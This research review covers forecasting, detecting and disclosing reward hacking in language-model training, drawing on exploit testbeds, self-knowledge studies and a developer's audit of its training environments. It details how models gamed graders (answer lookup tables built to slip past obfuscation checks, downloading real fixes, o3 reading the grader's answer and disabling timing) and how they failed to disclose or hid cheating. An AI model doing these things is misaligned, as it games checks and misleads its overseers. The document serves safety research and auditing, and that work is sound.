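The coding problems came from EleutherAI's testbed of 26 types of exploit, each with a grader vulnerable only to that type. One grader treated the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a success. Another left the expected answers in a module that the submitted program could import, and a third let the program supply the function that judged it. EleutherAI fine-tuned the model it was studying on 14 types and used 10 of the other 12 for testing.

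Early in the fine-tuning, the estimates were far too low:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The first measured rate is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap of five orders of magnitude between that rate and the estimate. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. The estimate at checkpoint 100 is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Developers therefore can't use a low estimate as evidence that a training run is safe.

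EleutherAI had more success using the trend. For each type of exploit, it fitted a line to the first few estimates and used the slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. It scored these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that passes 10% has a steeper slope than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.90 using checkpoints up to about step 5 and 1.00 using those up to about step 14. With openings written by Claude, the AUC was 0.52 at the later cutoff.

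The researchers consider this prediction task too easy. It had only 16 cases, and all six exploits that emerged came from the model fine-tuned on exploits. Two of the ten negative cases also came from that model, and the other eight came from control training in which the model didn't learn to hack. A predictor that could only identify which model had trained on exploits, and ranked that model's eight exploit types at random, would have an expected AUC of 0.90. To get a perfect score, it would also have to rank the six types that emerged above the two that didn't, which would happen by chance 1 time in 28.

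The result is also limited because EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches exploits from supplied examples, while reinforcement learning can only amplify what the model produces. EleutherAI chose fine-tuning because it allowed more experiments, made learning more predictable, and avoided software problems with GPT-OSS. The donor had also been trained on the exploits it was helping to predict. In a real run, a policy could find an exploit that no donor had been trained on.

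### Exploits without exploit reasoning

Because the estimates were low, EleutherAI examined how the early exploits had arisen. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in cases where it had produced an exploit without a supplied opening.

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Typical position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
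| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% of the way through |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% of the way through |

Most early exploits came from reasoning that looked like an ordinary attempt at the task, and exploiting began to look deliberate only later. The supplied openings mainly covered deliberate exploiting, so they missed most of the early exploits.

A search for particular words can miss reasoning that describes an exploit in other terms. The hints in the problem descriptions also resembled specifications, error logs or notes on how the grader worked, so a model might have followed one as part of the task. A model can also present plausible but fabricated reasoning that masks the exploit, which *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes as "implicit" reward hacking. The table shows that early exploits often lack exploit language, but it is plausible rather than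 proven that they were accidents.

Finished models more often explain what they are doing. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits, usually describing the shortcut as efficient or practical. Roth and colleagues let models play ten games of Wordle with a memory that carried over between games. The models often needed several games to find a hidden answer file, but once a model had used the file, it almost always did so again.

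If accidental exploits also come first in reinforcement learning, a model asked how it would cheat may list deliberate tricks and leave out the behaviour that training reinforces first, such as a careless program or a misread instruction. Asking the model which of its ordinary mistakes the grader would accept might produce a better forecast, although EleutherAI didn't test that. The forecast would also have to cover later training, because a model can start to repeat a rewarded mistake deliberately.

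### Understanding that grows before hacking

Beigi and colleagues tracked a model's understanding of exploits during reinforcement learning. They call this understanding PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation) and divide it into the abilities to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the grader will accept it, and explain how a wrong solution could pass.

The researchers trained their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on programming problems with the three loopholes described earlier. They measured its understanding from the reasoning it wrote while solving problems, its answers to direct questions, and its internal activations.

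For the direct questions, each saved checkpoint judged the same finished solutions in these three ways, without access to test results. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and their verdicts matched human labels in 92% of the cases checked.

The model's ability to assess correctness crossed the researchers' threshold at step 27, its ability to predict the grader's verdict at step 47, and its ability to reason about exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking began at step 164, when the hack rate reached 25% and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

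The early rise in correctness assessment scores may mean that the model became more definite before it became more accurate, because the scoring guide rewards a clear, well-supported verdict without checking whether it is right. At step 40, after this ability had supposedly emerged, the model treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200, it treated 14% of them as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. High scores for exploit reasoning are harder to earn without understanding, since the answer must describe a specific mechanism.

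For forecasting, the researchers combined the answers into one score, the share of fixed hacks on which the model scored at least 4 in all three areas. This score reached 0.35 at step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking began. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. They report that the score also crossed nearby thresholds before sustained hacking began, but the exact lead depends on the threshold.

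The combined score also added information to the current hack rate. The researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and recorded the hack rate 20 steps later:

| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle range | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that rarely hacked but understood exploits well was soon hacking more than one that already hacked often but understood them poorly. This is useful evidence that understanding could give early warning of hacking, but it doesn't measure prediction error on new runs or control for the training step. Both understanding and hacking increased over time, so checkpoints with high scores probably came later in training, and a forecast based only on the step number might have done nearly as well.

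### What the activations add

To measure understanding inside the model, Beigi and colleagues recorded its activations just before it answered each direct question. For each ability, they found a direction by subtracting the average activations before low-scoring answers at step 200 from the average before high-scoring ones. They then measured how strongly the activations at other checkpoints pointed in that direction.

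These directions distinguished high-scoring answers from others with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and of 0.81 to 0.86 on held-out types of exploit. The abilities became detectable with them at steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly earlier than they did in the model's answers. But the researchers derived the directions from a checkpoint well after hacking had begun. To warn of hacking in a new run, developers would need directions from an earlier run, and would have to show that those directions still worked in the new one.

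Removing all three directions reduced the hack rate by 26 percentage points and lowered accuracy on coding problems without a grader only slightly, from 61% to 59%. It also increased ordinary failures, so the directions seem to affect how the model responds to graders in general. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses activations to flag hacking before a model finishes its visible answer, but this method doesn't predict what training will reinforce.

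### High scores without hacking

The model's reasoning on the programming problems left out 32.7% of the exploit understanding it showed when questioned directly. The model may have concealed some of this, but the problems gave it no reason to discuss exploits, while the direct questions asked about them. The gap therefore measures what questioning can bring out rather than how much the model was hiding.

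Beigi and colleagues also took a copy of the model at step 180 and changed the reward to see how this would affect understanding and hacking. At that step, the model was already hacking 40% of the time and had a combined score of 0.74.

- With all three loopholes closed, the score was still 0.73 at the end of the test.
- With random rewards, it fell to about 0.15 over 70 steps, and the rate of hack-like answers was 4% to 7%.
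- With rewards from the complete tests, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the score stayed at about 0.73.

When the researchers switched from the complete tests back to the flawed ones, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The retained understanding may have sped up this return, although the model could also have kept other habits from its earlier hacking.

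These results show that the score can't predict hacking without information about the grader. A score above 0.7 accompanied frequent hacking under the flawed tests and almost none under the complete ones. The score doesn't rank models reliably either. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters finished with a higher score than the main Qwen model (0.82 versus 0.78) but a lower hack rate (48% versus 65%).

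The hardened and random-reward runs started from a model that already hacked, so they don't show whether exploitable rewards caused the understanding to develop. A stronger control would train the original model with a secure grader from the first step. If its scores rose in the same way, the increase might reflect general progress in judging code, but if they stayed low, the case that this understanding is a specific precursor to hacking would be much stronger.

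### Whether PRIME amounts to anticipation

PRIME gives warning before hacking becomes frequent, but the model itself only recognizes exploits in finished solutions and does not forecast them. The researchers also question the model during training, after the rewards have begun to change it. They tell it that the grader may be limited, and one question describes the kind of mismatch to look for.

The results give some reason to doubt that the same model could have foreseen its own exploits before training. Beigi and colleagues put the combined score at about 0.15 during the model's honest phase, so even when they showed it a hack, it rarely explained fully why the solution was wrong and how it could pass. Much of the understanding that predicted hacking seems to have developed during training. A model can't report understanding it doesn't yet have, though a more capable model might start with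 more.

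## What models know and say about their own behaviour

Models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in training. Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced this finding in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), and later studies disagree about how much self-knowledge it involves. If models could describe their own tendencies accurately, asking a model about its weaknesses could be an easier alternative to sampling its output or probing its activations.

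### Describing a habit learned from examples

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, with no text describing it, and then asked the models about themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats three of these experiments with open-weight models. In one, the model learns to choose a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain reward. In another, it learns to write programs with security flaws. In the third, it plays a game in which it tries to make the other player say a particular word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing its aim.

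Betley and colleagues found that models could state the policies they had learned when asked short, direct questions. One question asks whether the model prefers risk or safety, another asks it to rate the security of its code from 0 to 100, and a third asks which of ten listed words it wants the user to say. The training examples contained only choices, programs or conversations, so a model that answers differently after fine-tuning must be drawing on something fine-tuning changed in its weights.

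Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small that change can be. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A layer that normally multiplies its input x by a matrix W then computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx,

where training changes only the matrices A and B, r is the adapter's rank, and α is a scaling constant. With rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so Ax is just one number. The adapter can therefore only push the layer's output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

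The researchers also replaced the adapter with a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations to shift them in the same direction for every input. They derived one version from the adapter's effect on the activations and trained another directly. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the habit.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
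|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector taken from the adapter's effect | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A single vector produced nearly as many correct self-reports as fine-tuning throughout the model. The rank-1 figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers report results from the layer that worked best in each setting.

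The vectors for different habits had almost nothing in common. When the researchers applied the vector for risky choices to the questions about code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of answers counted as self-aware. Removing what one vector shared with the other made little difference to its effect. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning activates a general ability to self-examine. A simpler explanation is that one change makes the idea of risk more prominent everywhere, so the model both takes more risks and describes itself as a risk-taker. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting "context-specific 'self-aware personas'".

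### Whether the descriptions keep up with the behaviour

A useful self-report should change when the behaviour changes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Both kinds of data made the models more harmful in general. The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the change. At each stage, they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and asked them to rate themselves on traits such as honesty and harmfulness.

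Across the 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. But the self-ratings improved more than the behaviour. For the trivia models, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after the corrective training, while the self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales measure different things, so their levels needn't match, but a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how much the training had repaired the models.

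The correlation could also arise with little self-knowledge. Fine-tuning had made these models more likely to give harmful or shocking replies, and "I am evil" is such a reply. A self-report could therefore be accurate about a broad change in character but uninformative about a narrow habit, such as returning an object that compares equal to anything in a test.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses to individual prompts. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had therefore at least partly followed the change, although most were wrong.

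### Descriptions that fit other models equally well

Language models resemble one another, so a model could describe itself fairly accurately by describing AI assistants in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is a large study designed to separate self-knowledge from this general knowledge. It uses nine behavioural evaluations and nine models, three of which were run both with and without reasoning. Each evaluation has several conditions, and the study measures how often each model shows the behaviour in each condition. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

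The model then predicted its own rate for each condition. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model scores well if it correctly predicts the conditions in which it behaves worse. The researchers also asked the model the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and used other models' answers about themselves as predictions. Another predictor was the average of the rates measured for the other models.

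| Source of the prediction | Average over all evaluations | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| The model, shown its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same rates | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| The model, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.29 |
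| Same items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the same items | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The models' predictions improved with more information, but were never more accurate when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general. When the models saw the exact items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The frontier models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones did, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

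Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 10% of the reliable variation in the reward-hacking evaluation was specific to individual models, so there was little self-knowledge for the test to detect. Their case is stronger for two evaluations of how agents follow company policies, where most of the variation was model-specific and self-predictions were still poor (0.11 and 0.22 with the test items). But those evaluations involve long interactions, and the model saw only the opening state.

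The correlation of 0.89 means that the models tended to hack under the same conditions. It doesn't reflect differences in how often they hacked overall, which can be large, as Roth and colleagues found with their planted loopholes. The items also came from a public set of text questions, not from training environments. Still, a developer trying to predict which of several tasks a new model will hack would probably learn more from a similar model's record than from the new model's predictions about itself.

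Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Given only a description of the situation, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. An auditor can avoid much of this bias by asking which exploits a capable agent would use in the environment.

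### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Training can make models better at predicting themselves. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named `max` and `min`, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed them `a` and `b`.

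Each experiment gives a yes-or-no question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the model's description of the range. The answer is yes if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers trained two Qwen models on such questions about their own responses. Both became much better at answering questions from new investigations, including ones based on a different source of prompts. They also improved at judging whether a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer, a task the training hadn't covered.

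After this training, the two models performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same transcripts and had no special training. The researchers then tested whether a model has any advantage in predicting itself. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about their own behaviour and about each other's. In both cases, the outside model predicted the target as well as the target predicted itself.

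Like Blandfort and Pawar's results, this suggests that a model's predictions about itself rely on information that an observer could also use. If so, a developer has no strong reason to use the future policy as a forecaster instead of a more capable model. The policy's ordinary samples are still useful because they show directly what it tends to do, even if it can't describe those tendencies.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 access to three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features. None improved its predictions. The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier studies, but in those studies researchers had planted a habit by narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave conspicuous traces. Planted habits may also be easier for models to describe than natural ones. If so, the experiments that began with Betley and colleagues overstate how well models can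 describe their ordinary tendencies.

### Tendencies that training has yet to create

All these studies concern behaviour that a model already shows. An exploit that a policy will adopt at step 150 may not exist as a habit before training, so the model may have nothing to report. In the experiments of Bozoukov and colleagues, the self-reports came from a change that did not exist until fine-tuning made it.

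Deng and colleagues found that hacking depends partly on the training recipe, so even a model that knew its present tendencies perfectly would not know enough to forecast its own exploits. Forecasting them is closer to predicting the result of an experiment than to introspection. General knowledge about AI agents could help, since models seem to hack under similar conditions.

In published work, no one appears to have asked a model which exploits it would learn in an environment and then trained it there to check. Liu and colleagues came close, as did Zhang, but neither asked the model for a forecast.

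The controls in *Strangers to Themselves* would be valuable in a direct test. Suppose a model names five loopholes and later learns to use four of them. If a different model names the same five when asked about AI agents in general, the forecast is accurate and the developer could use it, but it is not evidence of self-knowledge. To show self-knowledge, the model would have to be right about itself where the general forecast was wrong, for instance by correctly predicting that it would ignore a loophole that most models use.

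Training a model to make such forecasts could also change the behaviour it is forecasting. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour, the models became better at some narrow self-predictions, but their behaviour also shifted, so the new predictions partly described the models as they were before fine-tuning. Developers could avoid this by training one copy to forecast and another to do the tasks, but the forecaster would then be predicting a slightly different model.

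### Admitting to exploits already used

A model's willingness to report exploits is easier to study after the model has used some. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes an early example. METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the step that would have let the grader measure its speed correctly. METR then asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

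On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploits did match the user's intention. METR also noted that models claimed they would never cheat and then cheated. O3's answers show that it could recognise an exploit after producing it, but METR didn't ask it to predict one. The exploits were easy to spot at the time because the model described them openly in its reasoning and output.

Studies from 2026 have found that models' disclosure of cheating depends heavily on whether anyone asks. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks with tests that no correct solution could pass, so any pass meant the model had cheated. The models cheated 55 times in the main study, always by writing a special case to satisfy the faulty test. Ghosh then told them the task was finished and asked them to report what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know.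 All 55 reports mentioned the special case.

When they were not asked for a report, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 cheated 52 times and never mentioned it, mostly because they wrote no visible text, so their silence is little evidence of concealment. A language model that read only the final reports caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the files and recorded actions caught 27. For these models and tasks, asking for a report was an effective way to find exploits.

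*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) found much less disclosure in other models. Agents worked on 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while two Claude models never cheated. The first three models recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of cases, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%.

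The researchers had also asked seven models about workplace dilemmas in which they could take a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. When answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Its answers would have been a very poor predictor of how it behaved as an agent.

The instructions to the agents may explain part of this gap. The agents were asked to write a function that followed the specification, but were also told that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the 280 further episodes involved cheating. Some models may have treated the tests as the real requirement rather than knowingly taking a forbidden shortcut, but their reports should still have mentioned the contradiction.

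*BAITBENCH* (2026) shows that an agent can report an exploit without admitting that anything is wrong. The benchmark plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two judges classed 681 runs as reward hacking. In 291 of these (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy, while in 113 (16.6%) it questioned whether the method was valid. An auditor who searched only for admissions of wrongdoing would miss the 291 runs, even though the agents had written down the information needed to find the loophole.

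### Why a rewarded model might withhold an exploit

A model that earns reward from an exploit may lose that reward if it reports the loophole and the developers close it. If developers penalise the exploits they detect, the model will score better when it exploits the grader quietly than when it explains what it did. Training will then favour silence, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

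*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a policy that understands how its developers supervise it could deliberately choose exploits they would miss and offer favourable reasons for them. Penalties might then teach it which kinds of misbehaviour go unnoticed. According to the paper, developers would find it hard to tell whether such a policy had improved or had learned to hack more subtly.

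METR cites work by OpenAI in which training a model not to exploit a task sometimes led it to cheat in ways that were harder for a monitor to detect. METR therefore recommends using a monitor to find loopholes and then fixing the grader, instead of punishing the model. In the multi-agent coding experiments discussed earlier, most models that learned to hack despite a prohibition also hid or disguised the hacking.

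But models often fail to report loopholes for simpler reasons than concealment. The model in SocioHack flagged only 37% of the loopholes that training had found, and it may not have recognised the rest. Beigi and colleagues found a gap between a model's reasoning and its answers to direct questions, but that doesn't necessarily reflect concealment either.

Blandfort and Pawar looked for hidden knowledge in models using list experiments, a method from survey research. Respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which ones. Researchers compare the answers for lists with and without a sensitive statement to estimate how many respondents would admit to it privately. The models revealed no more this way than when asked directly. This is some evidence that they lacked the knowledge, although Blandfort and Pawar say their tests can't fully distinguish ignorance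 from strategic misreporting.

A model also has less incentive to withhold exploits before training. If it has never trained in an environment, it has earned no reward from the loopholes there, and developers don't normally reward or penalise it for the exploits it lists. It would withhold them to protect future reward only if it cared about what happens in later training and understood that its answer could affect the grader. Earlier training might also have taught it a general habit of not mentioning exploits. Models partway through training are more likely to have this habit, so auditors who question intermediate checkpoints shouldn't treat a failure to mention exploits as evidence that the environment is sound.

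### Training models to report

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers can try to get a model into the habit of reporting its exploits. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested a method for this, called verbalisation fine-tuning, in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They added cues to the prompts that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and trained the model to acknowledge when a cue had influenced it. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using other kinds of cue to show which wrong answers would earn high reward.

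| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Responses with an undetected hack afterwards | Cue influence acknowledged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 6% | 94% |
| None | 88% | 11% |
| Training to ignore misleading cues | 99% | 1% |

The 6% rate of undetected hacks includes only responses that exploit a cue without saying so, so it doesn't mean that the model rarely hacked. The method made hacking visible, and the rate at which the model acknowledged it rose from 42% to 94% during reinforcement learning. Training the model to resist the cues gave the worst result, because the model learned to exploit them anyway and almost never said so.

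The exploit in these experiments was a sentence in the prompt, and the model only had to mention it. A loophole in a test program is harder to notice and explain. Results with planted hints can also exaggerate how well a method works elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues cite another technique for making explanations more faithful, which gained 35 percentage points with hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

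*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes OpenAI's work on "confessions", in which a model completes its task and then writes a separate confession. The confession earns reward for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task, so admitting an exploit does not reduce the model's reward, and the direct incentive to hide it is removed. The trained models left relatively few cases of misbehaviour unconfessed. In related work, models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more willing to admit hidden objectives.

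Both approaches train the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so they could affect its performance. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an adapter that is active only after the model finishes its answer. All these methods teach a model to report what it has already done. It is an open question whether a model trained to confess would also give a fuller list of the exploits it might use in future.

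Rewarding models for reports can also produce false ones. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models that judged whether programs were correct or buggy, and varied the reward for an honest "buggy" verdict relative to the reward for a bluff. Measurements on the models before training implied that they would begin to call correct programs buggy once the expected reward for honesty exceeded about 2.2 times the reward for a bluff. Honesty would rise from the start of training only at a ratio almost that high, so hardly any ratio would improve verdicts on buggy programs without harming verdicts on correct ones. Developers who reward a model for naming exploits in its environment could face the same problem, and would need to run each reported exploit before rewarding the model for it.

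## What developers found when they audited their own training environments

Developers can't depend on models to disclose exploits, so they inspect environments before a training run and search the transcripts during it. The fullest public record of this work is an appendix to *Avalon-M1*, in which the company General Reasoning describes training a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. The model mostly worked in teams, where a lead agent could bring in up to eight others that ran on the same weights and shared one reward. General Reasoning audited the environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

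### Searching the transcripts during a run

The developers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days, or about 70 to 680 per environment on average. For each session, they extracted every tool result, every error and the reason the session ended. They checked for results that should be impossible, such as two final scores for one session, and counted the sessions that technical failures had cut short. They also searched for signs of particular hacks, such as commands that read the grader's files, or feedback that resembled a reference answer.

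When many sessions ended on exactly the same score, the cause was usually a constant answer that earned partial credit. For the three best sessions in each environment, the developers rebuilt the submitted work from the record of edits and examined what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. General Reasoning mentions no language models in its account of these checks, so the results are evidence of what a policy can find in training, but not of how well language models audit environments.

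The table lists the kinds of loophole the audits found and the number of environments that needed at least one fix. An environment can appear in several rows.

| Loophole | Typical case | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked references | Feedback or error messages contain the answer, the marking rubric or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant answers | Always answering "fail", or repeating the input, earns much of the score | 16 |
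| Delegation | A program that the agent should write from scratch calls an existing tool | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The agent can find the solution in the project's history or in other files | 14 |
| Poor reward design | The reward grows with the number of tool calls, or passive play scores as well as active play | 11 |
| Lookup tables | The submitted program contains stored answers to the public tests | 2 |

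These are counts of repairs, and a repaired loophole isn't necessarily one that the policy exploited. In SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of bug-fixing tasks, every failed submission returned a list of the hidden tests and their results. A policy could use this information, but General Reasoning doesn't report in how many of the 60 environments the policy exploited a leak.

Many of the other repairs did not involve loopholes. Technical failures ended sessions in 49 environments, 34 had grading errors or broken tasks, and 23 blocked honest work or hid results from the agent. General Reasoning also treats technical failures as reward errors. If a crash produces a score of zero, the policy learns to avoid whatever it was doing, and some kinds of behaviour cause more crashes than others.

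### A lookup table that passed the check against lookup tables

In one environment, agents had to build a C compiler. They could see the test programs, and they had access to an existing compiler because the build needed parts of it. The designers foresaw that an agent might store the right outputs instead of writing a compiler, so the grader also tested each build on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing.

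One agent ran the existing compiler on the public programs and stored the outputs in a table. It labelled each output with a fingerprint of the program that ignored names, spacing and comments, so changing only those left the fingerprint the same. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. General Reasoning then altered the programs in ways that changed the fingerprint, such as adding redundant brackets or writing constants differently, and the table failed on 98.6% of them. Generating new programs for each build would fix the problem completely.

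The designers had anticipated this kind of exploit and built a defence, but it only worked against a cruder version. A model that warned before training that "the policy may store the answers" would have been right, but its warning would not have protected the environment. A useful audit also has to attack the defence, as the alternating hacker and fixer models do in the experiments on repairing benchmarks.

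### Exploits that moved when developers closed a route

Bug-fixing tasks often come from public projects, whose later history contains the real fix. Agents could read that history in one collection, OpenSWE, so General Reasoning removed everything after each task's starting point. In an audit after this change, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the real fix from the internet instead. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total reward. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from such downloads.

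General Reasoning concludes that closing one route often led agents to switch to another. The figures fit this explanation, but they would be stronger evidence alongside the share of sessions that used the internet before the repair, because some agents may have used both routes from the start. Because honest attempts rarely succeeded, training would have strongly favoured the downloads. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar shift in their controlled experiment, where hacking concentrated on whichever loophole they left open.

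The developers couldn't disconnect every environment from the network, because some tasks require agents to download packages or models. Instead, they wrote rules for what each environment may contact. These rules had to take account of the task, because a package service that the agent needs may also distribute a later version of the project that includes the fix.

A list of loopholes made before training can become outdated after the first repair, so an auditor should also ask what the policy would do if a particular loophole were closed. A model could answer that question before training, since the answer depends only on what other routes to the reward exist.

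Enforcing a task's requirements is more reliable than blocking the method used in the last exploit. Several environments required agents to build software from scratch in a given language. One submission was supposed to be a database server written in Rust, but it only started another server written in Python. Another copied an existing text-processing library into its source code under a new name. A safeguard against the first exploit had never worked, and the grader had continued without it and reported no error. General Reasoning now checks the source code and the build, since restrictions on a running program can't show who wrote it.

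### Scores that require no skill

In one graphics environment, the program was supposed to reject its input in 93% of the visible test cases of one type. A program that rejected everything got about 80% of each of the three highest scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest program scored 0.37. In another environment, a program that printed "error" for every input got 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

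A grader can resist constant answers and still reward guessing. In a cryptography environment, programs had to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. If v is the share of valid inputs that a program accepts and i is the share of invalid inputs that it rejects, the grader's score for each group of inputs was proportional to

v × i.

A program that accepts everything has v = 1 and i = 0, so it scores zero. But a program that flips a coin has v = i = 0.5 on average, and therefore receives a quarter of the available score. General Reasoning calculated that a simulated guesser would have scored about 12,200, while a partial implementation of the real task scored 1,500. One correction is to use Youden's J,

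J = v + i − 1,

which is 0 on average for both constant answers and coin flips, and 1 for a perfect program.

Developers can find these flaws before training, without predicting anything about the policy, by submitting empty, constant and random answers to each grader and checking that the scores are close to zero. General Reasoning now writes tests for this. A short audit before training would therefore have caught at least some of the loopholes it found during the run.

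Other loopholes depend on what the model remembers. In an environment where agents bet on past cricket matches, their bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with the 57.5% expected from a calibrated market. General Reasoning considers this consistent with the model having learned some of the results in pretraining. An auditor who reads only the environment's code can't detect this problem. The model that will be trained has an advantage as an auditor here, because developers can ask it about the matches and compare its answers with the results.

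### Is the policy the best auditor?

General Reasoning's first lesson from the run is that "the policy is the most thorough auditor". Many kinds of flaw appeared first in rollouts, after code review had missed them. This is plausible, since a policy makes far more attempts than most auditors and receives a reward whenever one works. People or programs still have to recognise the exploit in a transcript. Searches for known signs may miss a hack that resembles legitimate work, and it may never appear in the three best sessions.

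The pre-launch audit is also hard to judge. General Reasoning describes it in one sentence, without saying whether people or models carried it out or how many flaws they caught. Missing a few hundred flaws would be a respectable result if the audit caught 1,000, but would suggest that it was nearly useless if it caught 30. The table of repairs doesn't give this number because it covers only what the later audits found.

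Some environments may not have existed at the time of the first audit. General Reasoning added many of the public environments to the run later, as their developers released them. It also raised the session time limit from two hours to just over five during training, which may have made more elaborate exploits possible. The 305 repairs are therefore not a count of the problems an audit of the final environments would have missed.

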